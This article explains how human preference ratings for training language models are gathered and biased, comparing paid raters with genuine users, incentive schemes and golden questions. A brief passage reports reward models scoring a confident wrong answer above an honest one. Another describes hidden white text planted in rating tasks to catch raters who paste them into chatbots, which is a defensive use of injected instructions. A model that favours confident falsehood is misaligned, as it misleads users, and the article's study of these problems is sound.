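# Paid Raters, Genuine Users and the Bias of Rating Instructions

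## How human ratings are collected and used

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train and test those systems partly on human judgements. A person reads what a model wrote and picks the better of two answers, gives a score, or presses a thumbs-up button. Some of these people are paid raters, who judge model outputs for money. Others are genuine users, who rate answers while using the model for their own purposes. The two groups have different reasons to care about an answer. Paid raters also work from rating instructions, which are written criteria and examples provided by the task creator (the researcher or company that designs the rating task). Both the raters' motives and their instructions affect the ratings, and therefore the models trained on them.

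Developers use human judgement to train language models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent but not useful or safe. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. So developers ask people to compare answers and train the model on those comparisons. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

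### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write an email to a landlord about a broken boiler. The model produces two drafts. Draft A is three plain sentences. Draft B is four paragraphs long and very polite, and it cites a tenancy law. A rater picks B. The request, the two drafts and the label "B preferred" make up a preference pair, which usually doesn't include the rater's reasons.

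Projects vary slightly in how they collect ratings. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two replies at every turn. The workers could mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the team discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documents behind six families of models, reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT project, also from 2022, had raters rank four to nine answers at once, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. In every case the choice is relative, so the preferred answer may only be less wrong than the others.

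The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a number. The standard link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 1 higher than B, the probability that A is chosen is 1/(1 + e^−1), which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so a score of 5 has no meaning by itself.

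In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards the kind of answer that scores high, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Anthropic's team repeated the cycle roughly once a week with fresh choices from raters. A later method, Direct Preference Optimization, still relies on raters' choices but skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. Chalkidis found it in the reports on later Llama and Qwen models, from Meta and Alibaba.

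The reward model learns from whatever influenced the raters' choices, because the formula doesn't separate good reasons from bad ones. Suppose two answers are equally good but differ in length, and hurried raters pick the longer one 73% of the time because it looks thorough. The reward model will learn to score the longer answer one point higher, as if length were a merit. It will learn the same thing if unhurried raters pick the longer answer at the same rate because their instructions told them to favour detail.

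Random clicking by careless raters does less damage than a bias many raters share. If a fifth of raters choose at random, a true gap of 1 shrinks to about 0.78, and the better answer still comes out ahead. Collecting more labels doesn't correct a shared bias, and only makes it look more certain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises this concern about paid raters in particular, because they work inside the same managed production systems and the same conditions may bias many of them in the same direction. A thousand of their labels would then carry less information than a thousand independent ones. The paper presents this as a plausible, testable hypothesis, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

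Reward models do go wrong, though. On an Anthropic test item about how US presidential elections work, they scored a confident, well-written reply that gave the wrong number of electors much higher than one that admitted ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written the item by hand, so it looked unlike anything the reward models had trained on, and a single bad example doesn't prove much. But Bai and colleagues also report that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, which they could have checked by clicking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for long answers and for confident ones among the common errors in preference data, and says that fatigue, expertise and interface design also affect people's judgements.

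### Ratings that train and ratings that compare

Developers also use this kind of choice to find out which of two models people prefer. They show raters one answer from each model, count the wins, and convert the win rate into a rating, often on the Elo scale used in chess. The Elo scale expresses Bradley-Terry scores in different units. In the work of Bai and colleagues, a one-point difference in reward-model score equals about 174 Elo points, which corresponds to a 73% win rate.

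If raters favour long answers, training on their ratings changes how the model writes, and using their ratings to compare models changes which one comes out ahead, and perhaps which one a company releases. When the raters in both stages share the same habits, the comparison can't expose the bias, because the model has already been trained to suit those habits. Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred the trained model to hired professional writers about 57% of the time. However, the model had been trained on crowdworkers' choices, and the researchers cautioned that the result may not represent performance on real tasks.

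Task creators sometimes want different things from training ratings and evaluation ratings. InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater could therefore give a fluent answer with an error a good label in training and a bad one in the final evaluation, without changing their opinion of it.

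### Who gives the ratings

Crowdworkers take small tasks through online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A few workers can produce most of the data. At one stage of the Anthropic project, roughly twenty had produced about 80% of it. Contractors are usually screened more carefully. OpenAI hired about 40 for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, and chose them partly on how well their judgements matched the researchers' own.

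Since then the market has moved towards hired experts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the platforms that supply credentialed professionals to AI companies. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes lawyers, doctors and holders of doctorates grading model answers. Their work often involves more than choosing the better answer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Verge, follows a former content marketer called Katya. On her first project, several hundred people invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. On her second, she was paid to assess chatbot conversations in which the requests appeared to come from real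 users, many of them people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

Companies also collect ratings from the users of their products. ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two answers side by side and asked which they prefer. Other chat services put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures and records which one the user selects. According to Lambert, whether a company trains on these clicks or only uses them to compare models depends on the application. Ratings also come from public comparison sites. On the best known, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), visitors type a request, see answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. These voters are volunteers who may or may not need the answer.

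Some graders are language models. A developer can give a model written criteria and have it mark one answer as better, or have it write the better answer itself. Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, uses a published list of principles. Using a model avoids the effects of rater fatigue and haste, but the model still applies the task creator's wording to every pair.

### How much human data developers still collect

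Nobody outside the companies can say precisely how much human preference data they use. The early projects collected roughly 50,000 to 200,000 preference pairs, and Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. Published figures have been scarce since then. Meta's Llama 3 report acknowledges that models generated most of its training data, and Chalkidis found no explanation in the most recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic of whether or how the companies use human-collected data. Lambert likewise calls the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models unknown. Cost pushes newcomers towards AI feedback. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, the data arrives over about six weeks, and the buyer often has to discard much of the first batches.

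Spending by AI companies suggests that they still buy a great deal of human judgement. In December 2025, The Verge's *Feeding the machine* reported that investors and industry insiders roughly estimated AI labs' spending on training data that year at more than $10 billion. Hornstein and Weinberg put the annualized revenue of one supplier, Handshake, from AI training at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million. Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. In November 2026 its chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announced $750 million of new funding, partly to expand its work on evaluating and training models. But these sums cover far more than preference pairs. One contractor in Mint's story, for example, spent part of her time writing captions for video clips. The spending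 is therefore not a reliable guide to how many A-or-B choices go into a current model.

Companies publish even less about how they collect the data. Of the six model families in Chalkidis's survey, only InstructGPT came with its full rating instructions, while Anthropic's 2022 paper gave excerpts and screenshots. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model comes with both its complete human preference data and the methods behind it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, though some of that drop may come from revised indicators and the addition of new companies. Training data was among the most opaque topics. Anyone studying how raters behave therefore has to rely heavily on documents from 2022 and 2023, academic datasets and what workers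 tell journalists.

### Three things a rating might measure

In the boiler email example, the tenant wanted something short to send from a phone and would have chosen draft A, but the rater thinks draft B reads better. If the task creator's instructions tell raters to mark down legal claims that an answer doesn't support, the task creator expects the label to be A, for a reason the tenant never considered. If draft A had been a little rude, the tenant might still have wanted it, but the task creator might not have. In any of these cases, the data would record one label without noting whether it meant the draft the tenant would want, the one the rater preferred or the one the instructions favored.

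Only the user knows directly what they wanted, so a paid rater who sees another person's request has to guess. InstructGPT's raters mostly had to do this, since most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers. Anthropic's crowdworkers didn't have to guess because they wrote their own requests, although they wrote them because the job required it.

Some projects deliberately collect raters' own opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 paid raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were told to give their own opinion and ignore what the company or anyone else might value. Even then, a rater's opinion may be hard to determine. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and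 a third easy to act on. They also draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no settled view. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better, but they worry about value-laden and ambiguous cases.

The third target is what the task creator expects, and OpenAI favoured it by screening contractors for agreement with the researchers. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls this role "extension", meaning that raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Coyne describes two other roles. Raters can provide evidence about a fact, such as what a user wanted, though Coyne's own examples are truth and community standards. Or their views can have authority because they represent the public. That last role requires a random or representative group of people, and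 designers who have agreed to be bound by their views, so merely asking raters for their opinion doesn't create it.

What counts as a mistake depends on the target. If the aim is extension, a rater who departs from the designers' answer is wrong, and the designers can overrule the label. If the aim is to learn what different people think, disagreement between raters is part of the result, and removing dissenters damages the data. Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of choices, where coin-flipping would give 50%. Bai and colleagues called that poor, but they had mostly told the crowdworkers to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. If the aim is to collect raters' own views, 63% agreement is not evidence of bad work.

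## What pay and monitoring reward a rater for doing

A tenant who picks the worse draft of the boiler email may wait longer for a repair, while a paid rater earns the same fee whichever draft they pick. This difference in what they gain from judging well is the motivation gap. Task creators try to close it with pay and checks, but both can reward something other than good judgement.

Paid rating is an example of what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal (the task creator) pays an agent (the rater) for work whose quality depends on effort the principal can't see. A click on "B" looks the same after three minutes of reading as after five seconds. The rater gains pay and continued access to work. Access matters because task creators often admit only people with a good record. *Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of video labelling, recruited only workers with an approval rate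 of at least 98% over at least 1,000 tasks. Judging takes time and attention, and a wrong label doesn't reduce the rater's pay or access to work unless somebody catches it and acts on it.

### Pay by the item and pay by the hour

A rater who is paid by the item and works twice as fast earns twice as much per hour. Hourly pay removes that reward for speed but doesn't reward care, since an inattentive rater earns as much per hour as one who reads each pair closely. It also means the task creator pays more for each label when raters work slowly.

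Bai and colleagues used both per-task and hourly pay. They sent their high-priority tasks to about 30 "select" workers, roughly half from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which pays by the task, and half from Upwork, where hourly pay is easy to arrange. The MTurk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons. The researchers say this was because these workers chose to take on more work and their pay structure encouraged quicker conversations. They also found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations where they could pay by the hour.

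The project trained its reward models mostly on labels from people whose pay rewarded speed, though none of this proves that the faster labels were worse. The researchers did make the piece rate less harsh by raising it when a slower model made conversations take longer and by paying bonuses to MTurk workers who ran into technical problems.

### What it takes to make care pay

The usual remedy is the hidden test question, an item with an answer the task creator has already fixed, mixed in with the real work. An invented example shows how large the penalty for failing one may have to be. Suppose a comparison pays $0.50. Careful judging takes 3 minutes and fails 20% of hidden tests, because some of them are hard or debatable. A quick look takes 1 minute and fails 35%. One item in ten is a hidden test, and each failure costs the rater *F* dollars. The rater's average earnings per minute are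 then

careful: (0.50 − 0.10 × 0.20 × *F*) / 3

quick: (0.50 − 0.10 × 0.35 × *F*) / 1

Care pays better when the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 3 gives

0.50 − 0.02*F* > 1.50 − 0.105*F*

0.085*F* > 1.00

*F* > 11.76

For careful work to pay better than quick work, each failure has to cost the rater more than about $11.80, some 24 times the pay for an item. Without any penalty, the quick rater makes $30 an hour and the careful one $10. At the break-even penalty, both make about $5.30 an hour. A fine large enough to discourage haste would therefore also take nearly half of the careful rater's income, and many careful raters would leave.

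A task creator is more likely to remove a rater from the project than to charge them $12. If each failure carries a one-in-ten chance of removal, the future work has to be worth about $118 to the rater for that risk to match the charge. A rater with plenty of other offers may not value it that highly.

Doubling the pay to $1 an item doubles the break-even penalty because rushing earns more too, although better-paid raters also have more to lose if they are removed. Doubling the share of hidden tests halves the break-even penalty. Clearer test questions mainly protect careful raters. If careful raters fail only 2% of tests and hasty ones still fail 35%, the break-even penalty falls to about $9.70, and a careful rater keeps about $9.60 an hour.

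The example assumes that raters care only about money per minute, that another item is always waiting, and that extra time makes a judgement more accurate. The last assumption can fail. In *Much Ado About Time*, workers who spent longer labelling videos were only marginally more accurate. The correlation between time and recall (the share of the correct labels they found) was 0.23, and between time and precision (the share of their labels that were right) it was 0.04. Comparing two long answers is a different task, but there too a slower rater may not be more accurate.

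### Two proposals for contracts

Two 2025 papers, by largely the same team, model the problem mathematically for preference pairs. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that a rater judges each pair carefully with some probability *η* and otherwise picks at random. Careful choices match the wider population's preferences, so if 70% of people prefer draft A, a careful rater picks A 70% of the time. The rater chooses *η* by weighing pay against effort. In the model, raters dislike risk, so they value an uncertain payment averaging $10 less than a certain $10, and each equal increase in *η* takes at least as much effort as the one before.

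Suppose an expert now labels some of the same pairs. The rater agrees with the expert with probability

(1 + *cη*) / 2

where *c* measures how clear-cut the pairs are and how far the expert and the population lean the same way. If each would pick draft A 70% of the time, *c* is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%, and it takes many pairs to tell 58% from 50%. On three of four existing preference datasets, the researchers calculated that an expert would have to check 100 to 500 items per rater, even under optimistic assumptions. The fourth dataset had mostly clear choices and needed far fewer. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, the expert might have to redo several hundred, and the company could simply have hired the expert to do the rating.

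The paper's alternative is to show raters some pairs twice. A careful rater should nearly always repeat the earlier choice (99% of the time, in one set of its calculations), while a rater who chooses at random repeats it half the time. This check requires no expert and no agreement about which answer is better.

The case for relabelling rests on the model and the four datasets, not on a trial with raters. The model also assumes that every hasty judgement is a coin flip. A rater who always picks the longer draft would take two seconds and still pass a relabelling check, because they would give the same answer each time.

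The paper then compares two ways of paying raters for their scores on the checks. A company can pay a fixed bonus to everyone who scores above a pass mark, or it can use a linear contract, in which pay rises by the same amount for each extra point. Under either scheme, the company does worse than it would if it could observe effort directly. With *n* checked items, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* under the linear contract, but only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) under the bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 would therefore cut the loss to about a quarter under the linear contract and to about 44% under the bonus.

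The bonus does worse because raters can reduce their effort until they are only just above the pass mark, where bad luck may still lose them the bonus. People who dislike risk want to be compensated for it. The paper's result therefore favours linear pay, but if raters didn't mind risk, linear pay would work perfectly however few items the company checked.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, focus on the pass-mark bonus, which they say gives the company clearer control over how much effort a rater chooses. They ask which hidden test questions, commonly called "golden questions", should decide who earns it. Their theory suggests that the answer should be nearly certain and that the question should look like the rest of the work. To find such questions, they run a reward model over the pairs and keep those on which it is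 most confident. They advise using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred, because raters can learn to game a small set.

Researchers recruited 90 people through Prolific, a site for finding paid study participants. Each person chose the safer of two answers in nine pairs, two of which were tests. They earned £1, plus £0.50 if they got both tests right. Half the participants saw ordinary-looking test pairs. The other half saw the same pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, a common kind of attention check in surveys.

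Raters who passed the ordinary-looking tests got 92.2% of the other seven pairs right, and those who failed got 81.1%. With the announced tests, those who passed got 90.3% right and those who failed got 83.3%. The ordinary-looking tests separated good raters from poor ones better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7, but the experiment had few people and few questions. Everyone in it could earn the bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, unlike many real preference pairs.

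### Good enough answers and borrowed ones

Raters can save effort without clicking at random by satisficing, which means settling for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. For example, a rater might read draft A, find nothing wrong with it and only skim draft B. If many raters do this, their labels will probably be biased towards drafts that make a good first impression because of their polish or position on the screen.

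Raters can also ask a chatbot. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a project in which raters compared two AI-written research plans. One rater was caught using a language model during the pilot. The researchers then added warnings to the instructions, along with lines in white text on a white background. A rater wouldn't see these lines, but a chatbot would read them if the rater pasted in the whole task. Half-hearted judgement, or judgement taken from a chatbot, matters more here than in most clerical work because the developer wants to know what people prefer and may record another model's preference as a person's.

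Using AI and giving useless answers can replace each other. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 paid participants a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They point out that people who answer scientific surveys gain only money from them, so some will want to finish as fast as possible. They checked whether participants copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, and also asked them directly about AI use. By these signs, 8% of participants on Prolific had used AI on the basic version of the survey, against 83.7% on MTurk. When the researchers disabled copying and pasting for another group on MTurk, estimated AI use was lower, though still at least 27.5%. But 29.4% of that group gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, or "traffic jam" to one about data policies.

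The newest measurement gives a much lower figure for Prolific. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but AI help appeared in only 1% of submissions, and the rate didn't rise over that period. Five percent of the workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions.

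These figures measure different things. Xu and Malkin counted people who answered a single survey with open questions, which are easy to answer with pasted text. Sehgal and colleagues counted submissions across more than 127,000 studies of every kind. Their 1% may be too low, because three quarters of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month and the study didn't include those histories. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the study selected regular ChatGPT users. The gap between Prolific and MTurk shows how much the choice of platform matters, and neither study covers the commercial vendors that supply AI companies.

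Sehgal and colleagues also found that about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, while Prolific's optional AI detector screens only open-ended questions. Pay in their study didn't depend on doing the work unaided. Task creators approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, practically the same share as for the others. Where the instructions explicitly banned AI, workers were paid for all 60 submissions with a known payment decision. In the invented example, such a ban sets *F* at zero.

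Task creators often don't know when crowdworkers' answers are AI-written. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers said they had seen AI-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had received such answers without noticing.

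AI help can improve labels if the task creator knows about it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that collected preference pairs to train reward models, reports that people working with language models produced better labels than people alone. The improvement was mainly on objective tasks such as maths and coding, where a model with tools can check the answer. The project also found strong biases in the models' own labels.

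*PrivacyAlign* (2026) has raters choose between two answers and explain their choice in writing before they see an AI-written comparison. They may then revise, but their original judgement stays on record. The study also set a minimum length for the explanation, added warnings about contradictions, and removed all the work of raters it found careless. Having to write a reason slows a hasty choice, though a rater could also get the reason from a chatbot.

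### Whether more money buys better judgement

Experiments on ordinary crowdwork have found different effects of pay on quality. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), which presents a toolkit for collecting data from crowdworkers, lists some studies in which quality rose with pay and one in which it rose up to a point and then fell. In others, including a 2009 study by Mason and Watts, pay changed how fast people finished but not how well they did.

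*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) reports one of the better tests, which randomly assigned 800 MTurk workers to four payment schemes for a spot-the-difference task. Workers who received higher base pay or an unexpected bonus found more differences than those who received only low base pay. Workers who knew from the start that a bonus depended on their performance found the most. The researchers think that even higher base pay worked through self-interest, because better-paid workers lose more if the task creator rejects their work. That fits the invented example, where higher pay encourages care only if the rater can lose the money for a bad label.

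The effect of paying raters extra for accuracy can be small. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) tested 307 people on an image-labelling task with a base payment of £4.50. Offering some of them a further £3 for accuracy raised accuracy by about 3%, and clear written rules were a cheaper way to improve it.

In a survey of MTurk workers by *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), respondents said that higher pay and bonuses both made them try harder. But one explained that extremely high rates make people rush to complete as many items as possible before other workers take them all. Some gave little weight to bonuses from unfamiliar task creators, who might never pay them. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021) cites a mean MTurk wage of $3.13 an hour and argues that very low pay also causes problems, because people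 with rent due take whatever tasks are available, then skimp on the instructions and the work to make the money cover their time.

This work suggests that tying pay to quality improves quality, and that a raise alone may or may not help. But the two trials with the clearest results used tasks with right answers, such as finding the differences between two pictures. Many preference pairs have no answer key, so a task creator who wants to pay for accuracy has to invent one.

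### Raters who take care anyway

Researchers find better behaviour than they would if people responded only to money. The workers in the ChatGPT study used the tool every week and almost never lost a payment for using it on a task, yet they did 99% of their submissions without visible help from it. Some may have feared losing their accounts, and a chatbot doesn't always save time. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected AI users took longer than the others (a median of about 10 minutes against 6), although that difference could be due to chance. Still, a rate of 1% is hard to explain unless many of these workers preferred to do the work themselves, out of honesty or interest in the studies.

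Anthropic's select workers also did things their pay didn't require. They talked with the researchers every day on Slack, a workplace chat service, and reported bugs and slow responses as they ran into them. The researchers had chosen them for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, so their behavior is weak evidence about the average crowdworker. But it does show that a task creator can find and keep engaged raters, and that doing so may work better than fining indifferent ones.

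### Whose answer a hidden test rewards

Hidden tests may keep raters attentive, but they reward agreement with the task creator's answer. Suppose the boiler email is a test item and the task creator has marked draft B as correct because it is thorough. A rater who imagines a tenant typing on a phone will pick draft A and lose the bonus. Another rater, who has noticed that this client likes thorough answers, will pick B without thinking about the tenant. The task creator may be right to want B, but the test result doesn't show which rater thought harder about the user.

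Bai and colleagues describe the same pressure in standard quality control, which gives raters an incentive to bring their labels closer to the researchers' labels, and gives newcomers an incentive to bring theirs closer to those of experienced raters. They found this method hard to apply to open-ended conversations. When they had crowdworkers review one another's choices, workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because replies to difficult questions are harder to rank. A bonus for agreement would have given those workers a reason to ask easier questions.

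Using only test questions with nearly certain answers makes the tests fairer. In the golden-questions experiment, a reward model trained on the same dataset gave the expected answer a probability above 99.99% on both test pairs. But if raters learn that the test answers are always obvious, a rater who struggles to choose between two drafts can be fairly sure that nobody is checking that pair.

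## How paid participants and real users behave when they use a system

Paid participants and real users have different motivations, which affect what they ask a system as well as how they judge its answers. A tenant who gets a useless email from a chatbot can explain what's wrong with it and try again, or give up and phone the landlord, depending on how badly they want the boiler fixed. A paid participant assigned to "get help writing to a landlord" is finished when the researcher marks the task complete, whether or not the email would have worked.

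Paid participants may accept a wrong answer because it ends the task, but they may also sit through a tedious conversation that a genuine user would abandon, because leaving early could cost them the payment. Most of the direct comparisons involve phone systems and chatbots from before 2021. They are dated, but no later work has measured this behaviour as directly.

### Callers with a bus to catch

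In the 2000s, people in Pittsburgh who phoned for bus times after the operators had gone home reached Let's Go, an automated system that asked where they were, where they were going and when. Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) used it to compare recruited subjects with real users in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*. They first reviewed 15 earlier studies to see how researchers usually tested such systems, then did the same.

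The researchers recruited 39 native English speakers from the University of Pittsburgh, who called from a landline in the lab and worked through three set trips in order. Maps and pictures described the trips, so that written wording wouldn't influence what the subjects said. The subjects were paid for their time, with no bonus for finding the right bus. The researchers compared the 102 usable calls from these sessions with 200 calls that the public made over four days.

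The subjects took more turns per call, said more in each turn and spoke faster than callers from the public, who interrupted the system more, asked for help more often and used the phone's keypad more. The system completed 80.7% of the subjects' calls and 67% of the public's. However, a call counted as complete if the system had collected enough details to look up a bus and read out a result, even if it had misheard the destination, so the higher rate doesn't prove that subjects got more correct answers. The structure of the conversations, such as how often the system asked for details or confirmed them, was similar in both groups.

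Ai and colleagues concluded that the subjects were more patient and tried harder, the opposite of what one would expect if pay made people careless. But members of the public could have good reason to hang up, such as seeing their bus coming, which subjects in a lab did not. The study also can't separate the effect of pay from those of place and population. Background noise was all that 20% of the public's opening utterances contained, compared with 2% of the subjects'.

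Most callers from the public opened with a bus route number, while subjects often opened with a place. This difference is hard to explain as noise. Many members of the public already knew which bus they wanted and only needed the time. The subjects asked about getting from one place to another because the researchers had written tasks about that.

People with their own goals don't always use a system for less time. In *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks*, Russell and Grimes found that people spent longer on their own searches than on assigned ones, but made fewer queries and different kinds of queries. A person may want to linger over a subject that interests them but finish quickly when using a phone at a bus stop.

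### A controlled test that picked a different winner

These differences can change which system looks best. In the Spoken Dialog Challenge, research teams built competing versions of the Pittsburgh bus information line. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, describes a controlled test of four systems, followed by a live test of the three most stable. The callers in the controlled test were mostly speech researchers from around the world, not crowdworkers. Few of them knew Pittsburgh, and they worked from set scenarios.

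| System | Calls completed, controlled | Calls completed, live | Words misrecognised, controlled | Words misrecognised, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

Anyone choosing a system from the controlled test would have picked System 3, which led System 4 by 15 points. With live callers, System 4 led System 3 by 7 points. Each gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The drops for Systems 1 and 4, however, are small enough to be due to chance.

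Black and colleagues attribute much of the variation in live results to speech recognition. System 4 asked for one detail at a time, which probably made the public's replies easier to recognise. The speech researchers may have talked in much the same way however a system prompted them. Live calls were also shorter than the researchers' calls on every system (111 seconds against 155 on System 1). Some people may have hung up because their bus had arrived, and those calls counted as failures.

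### Agreeing to the wrong food

Maxine Eskenazi, who worked on both bus studies, later argued that researchers should avoid paid users altogether. In *Beyond Turing*, Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019) define real users as people who have "some personal need for what the agent offers" and a goal they set themselves. The need can be practical, or it can be for enjoyment or companionship. Under this definition, a crowdworker who is paid to test a system and later returns unpaid because it was useful is a real user on the second visit.

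They claim that paid participants will abandon part of their assigned goal if insisting on it would lengthen the conversation. Their example comes from a public collection of conversations with a restaurant-finding system. A paid participant asks for a restaurant in the south of town and then specifies Eritrean food. The system misunderstands and asks whether any kind of food will do, and the participant says yes. In a second version, the user objects, repeats the request and explains that Eritrean food is similar to Ethiopian or Somali food.

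Eskenazi and colleagues label the second version as a real user's dialogue in their figure, but they say in the text that they constructed it to illustrate what a real user might have said. They are therefore comparing one observed conversation with one invented reply. They don't count how often paid participants or real users accept wrong answers. They cite the 2007 bus study as evidence that real users refuse wrong answers, but that study didn't measure this.

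The paper has related data on how much a user's next message reveals about the system's last one. Its four authors rated replies from the system, first seeing only the conversation up to that point and then also seeing what the user said next. On a sample of Let's Go calls, inter-rater agreement rose from 0.36 to 0.62 once they could see the next message, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only 30 samples, those figures are rough. But if the next message is that informative, a participant who says "yes" to the wrong food seriously distorts the record by making the conversation look like a success.

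### Players who could leave

*Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) describes a free online game through which researchers at Facebook found people who wanted to talk to a model and could stop whenever they liked. Each player took a character in a medieval fantasy world and talked to another character played by a model. After both had sent six messages, the player could continue with a new partner, switch characters or quit. An automatic scorer awarded stars for good role-play, and a leaderboard showed the totals. The researchers spent money only on advertisements to attract players.

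When the researchers froze the dataset, 13,188 players had contributed, and the training portion contained about 231,000 of their messages. An earlier dataset based on the same fantasy world contained about 111,000 messages from 1,052 crowdworkers. The game data cost one fifth as much per utterance.

Players also wrote shorter messages than crowdworkers, averaging 11.9 words to the crowdworkers' 18.3. They used "u" 28 times as often as crowdworkers, "smiles" about 13 times as often and "stab" 8.5 times as often, and were four times as likely to say "goodbye". Crowdworkers used "peasant" and "fields" about twice as often as players. Shuster and colleagues describe players as looking for excitement and crowdworkers as willing to discuss last year's harvest.

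To compare the two kinds of training data, the team had models pick the human's actual reply from 20 candidates. With equal amounts of data, the model trained on game conversations was right 83.6% of the time and the one trained on crowdworkers' conversations 80.6%. The test conversations also came from the game, which gave the first model an advantage. When the team added game data over three rounds of training, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 87.6% on game conversations but by only about a point or less on two sets of crowdworkers' conversations, so testing only on crowdworkers' conversations would have missed most of the improvement.

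The researchers also measured how often players chose to continue after a conversation, which ranged from 68% to 75% depending on the model. Adding about 51,000 examples from the game to the crowdworkers' data raised the rate by only 1.3 percentage points, give or take 0.7. Two technical changes to the model each raised it by about 2.5 points, and offering players more choices about what to do next raised it by 3.3.

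Shuster and colleagues claim that, per utterance, training on the game data did more to make players continue than training on crowdworker data. This experiment doesn't establish that, because they didn't deploy a model trained only on game data, or one trained on an equal amount of extra crowdworker data. Some of the 1.3 points may have come from having more examples.

Players' freedom to leave revealed a problem that paid testing might have missed. A larger model made fewer mistakes than a smaller one, but players were about 3 points less likely to continue after talking to it. To find out why, the researchers paid crowdworkers to hold conversations of a fixed length with each model. The workers marked 5.3% of the larger model's messages as repetitive or boring, against 2.1% for the smaller one, yet gave the two models almost identical overall scores (3.69 and 3.67). They marked boring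 messages when asked to, but they had to finish the conversation to complete the task. With only about 90 conversations per model, the test could have missed a modest difference in overall scores.

The game differed from the earlier crdowdwork in much more than pay. Players talked to a model and saw their scores, while the crowdworkers had talked to each other. The advertisements presumably attracted people who like role-play, and some of the stabbing may reflect what such people enjoy. Under Eskenazi's definition, they are real users because they came to have fun. But the tenant with the broken boiler isn't looking for fun, and the continue rate would be a poor measure of success for them, since they might stop using the chatbot because it had solved their problem.

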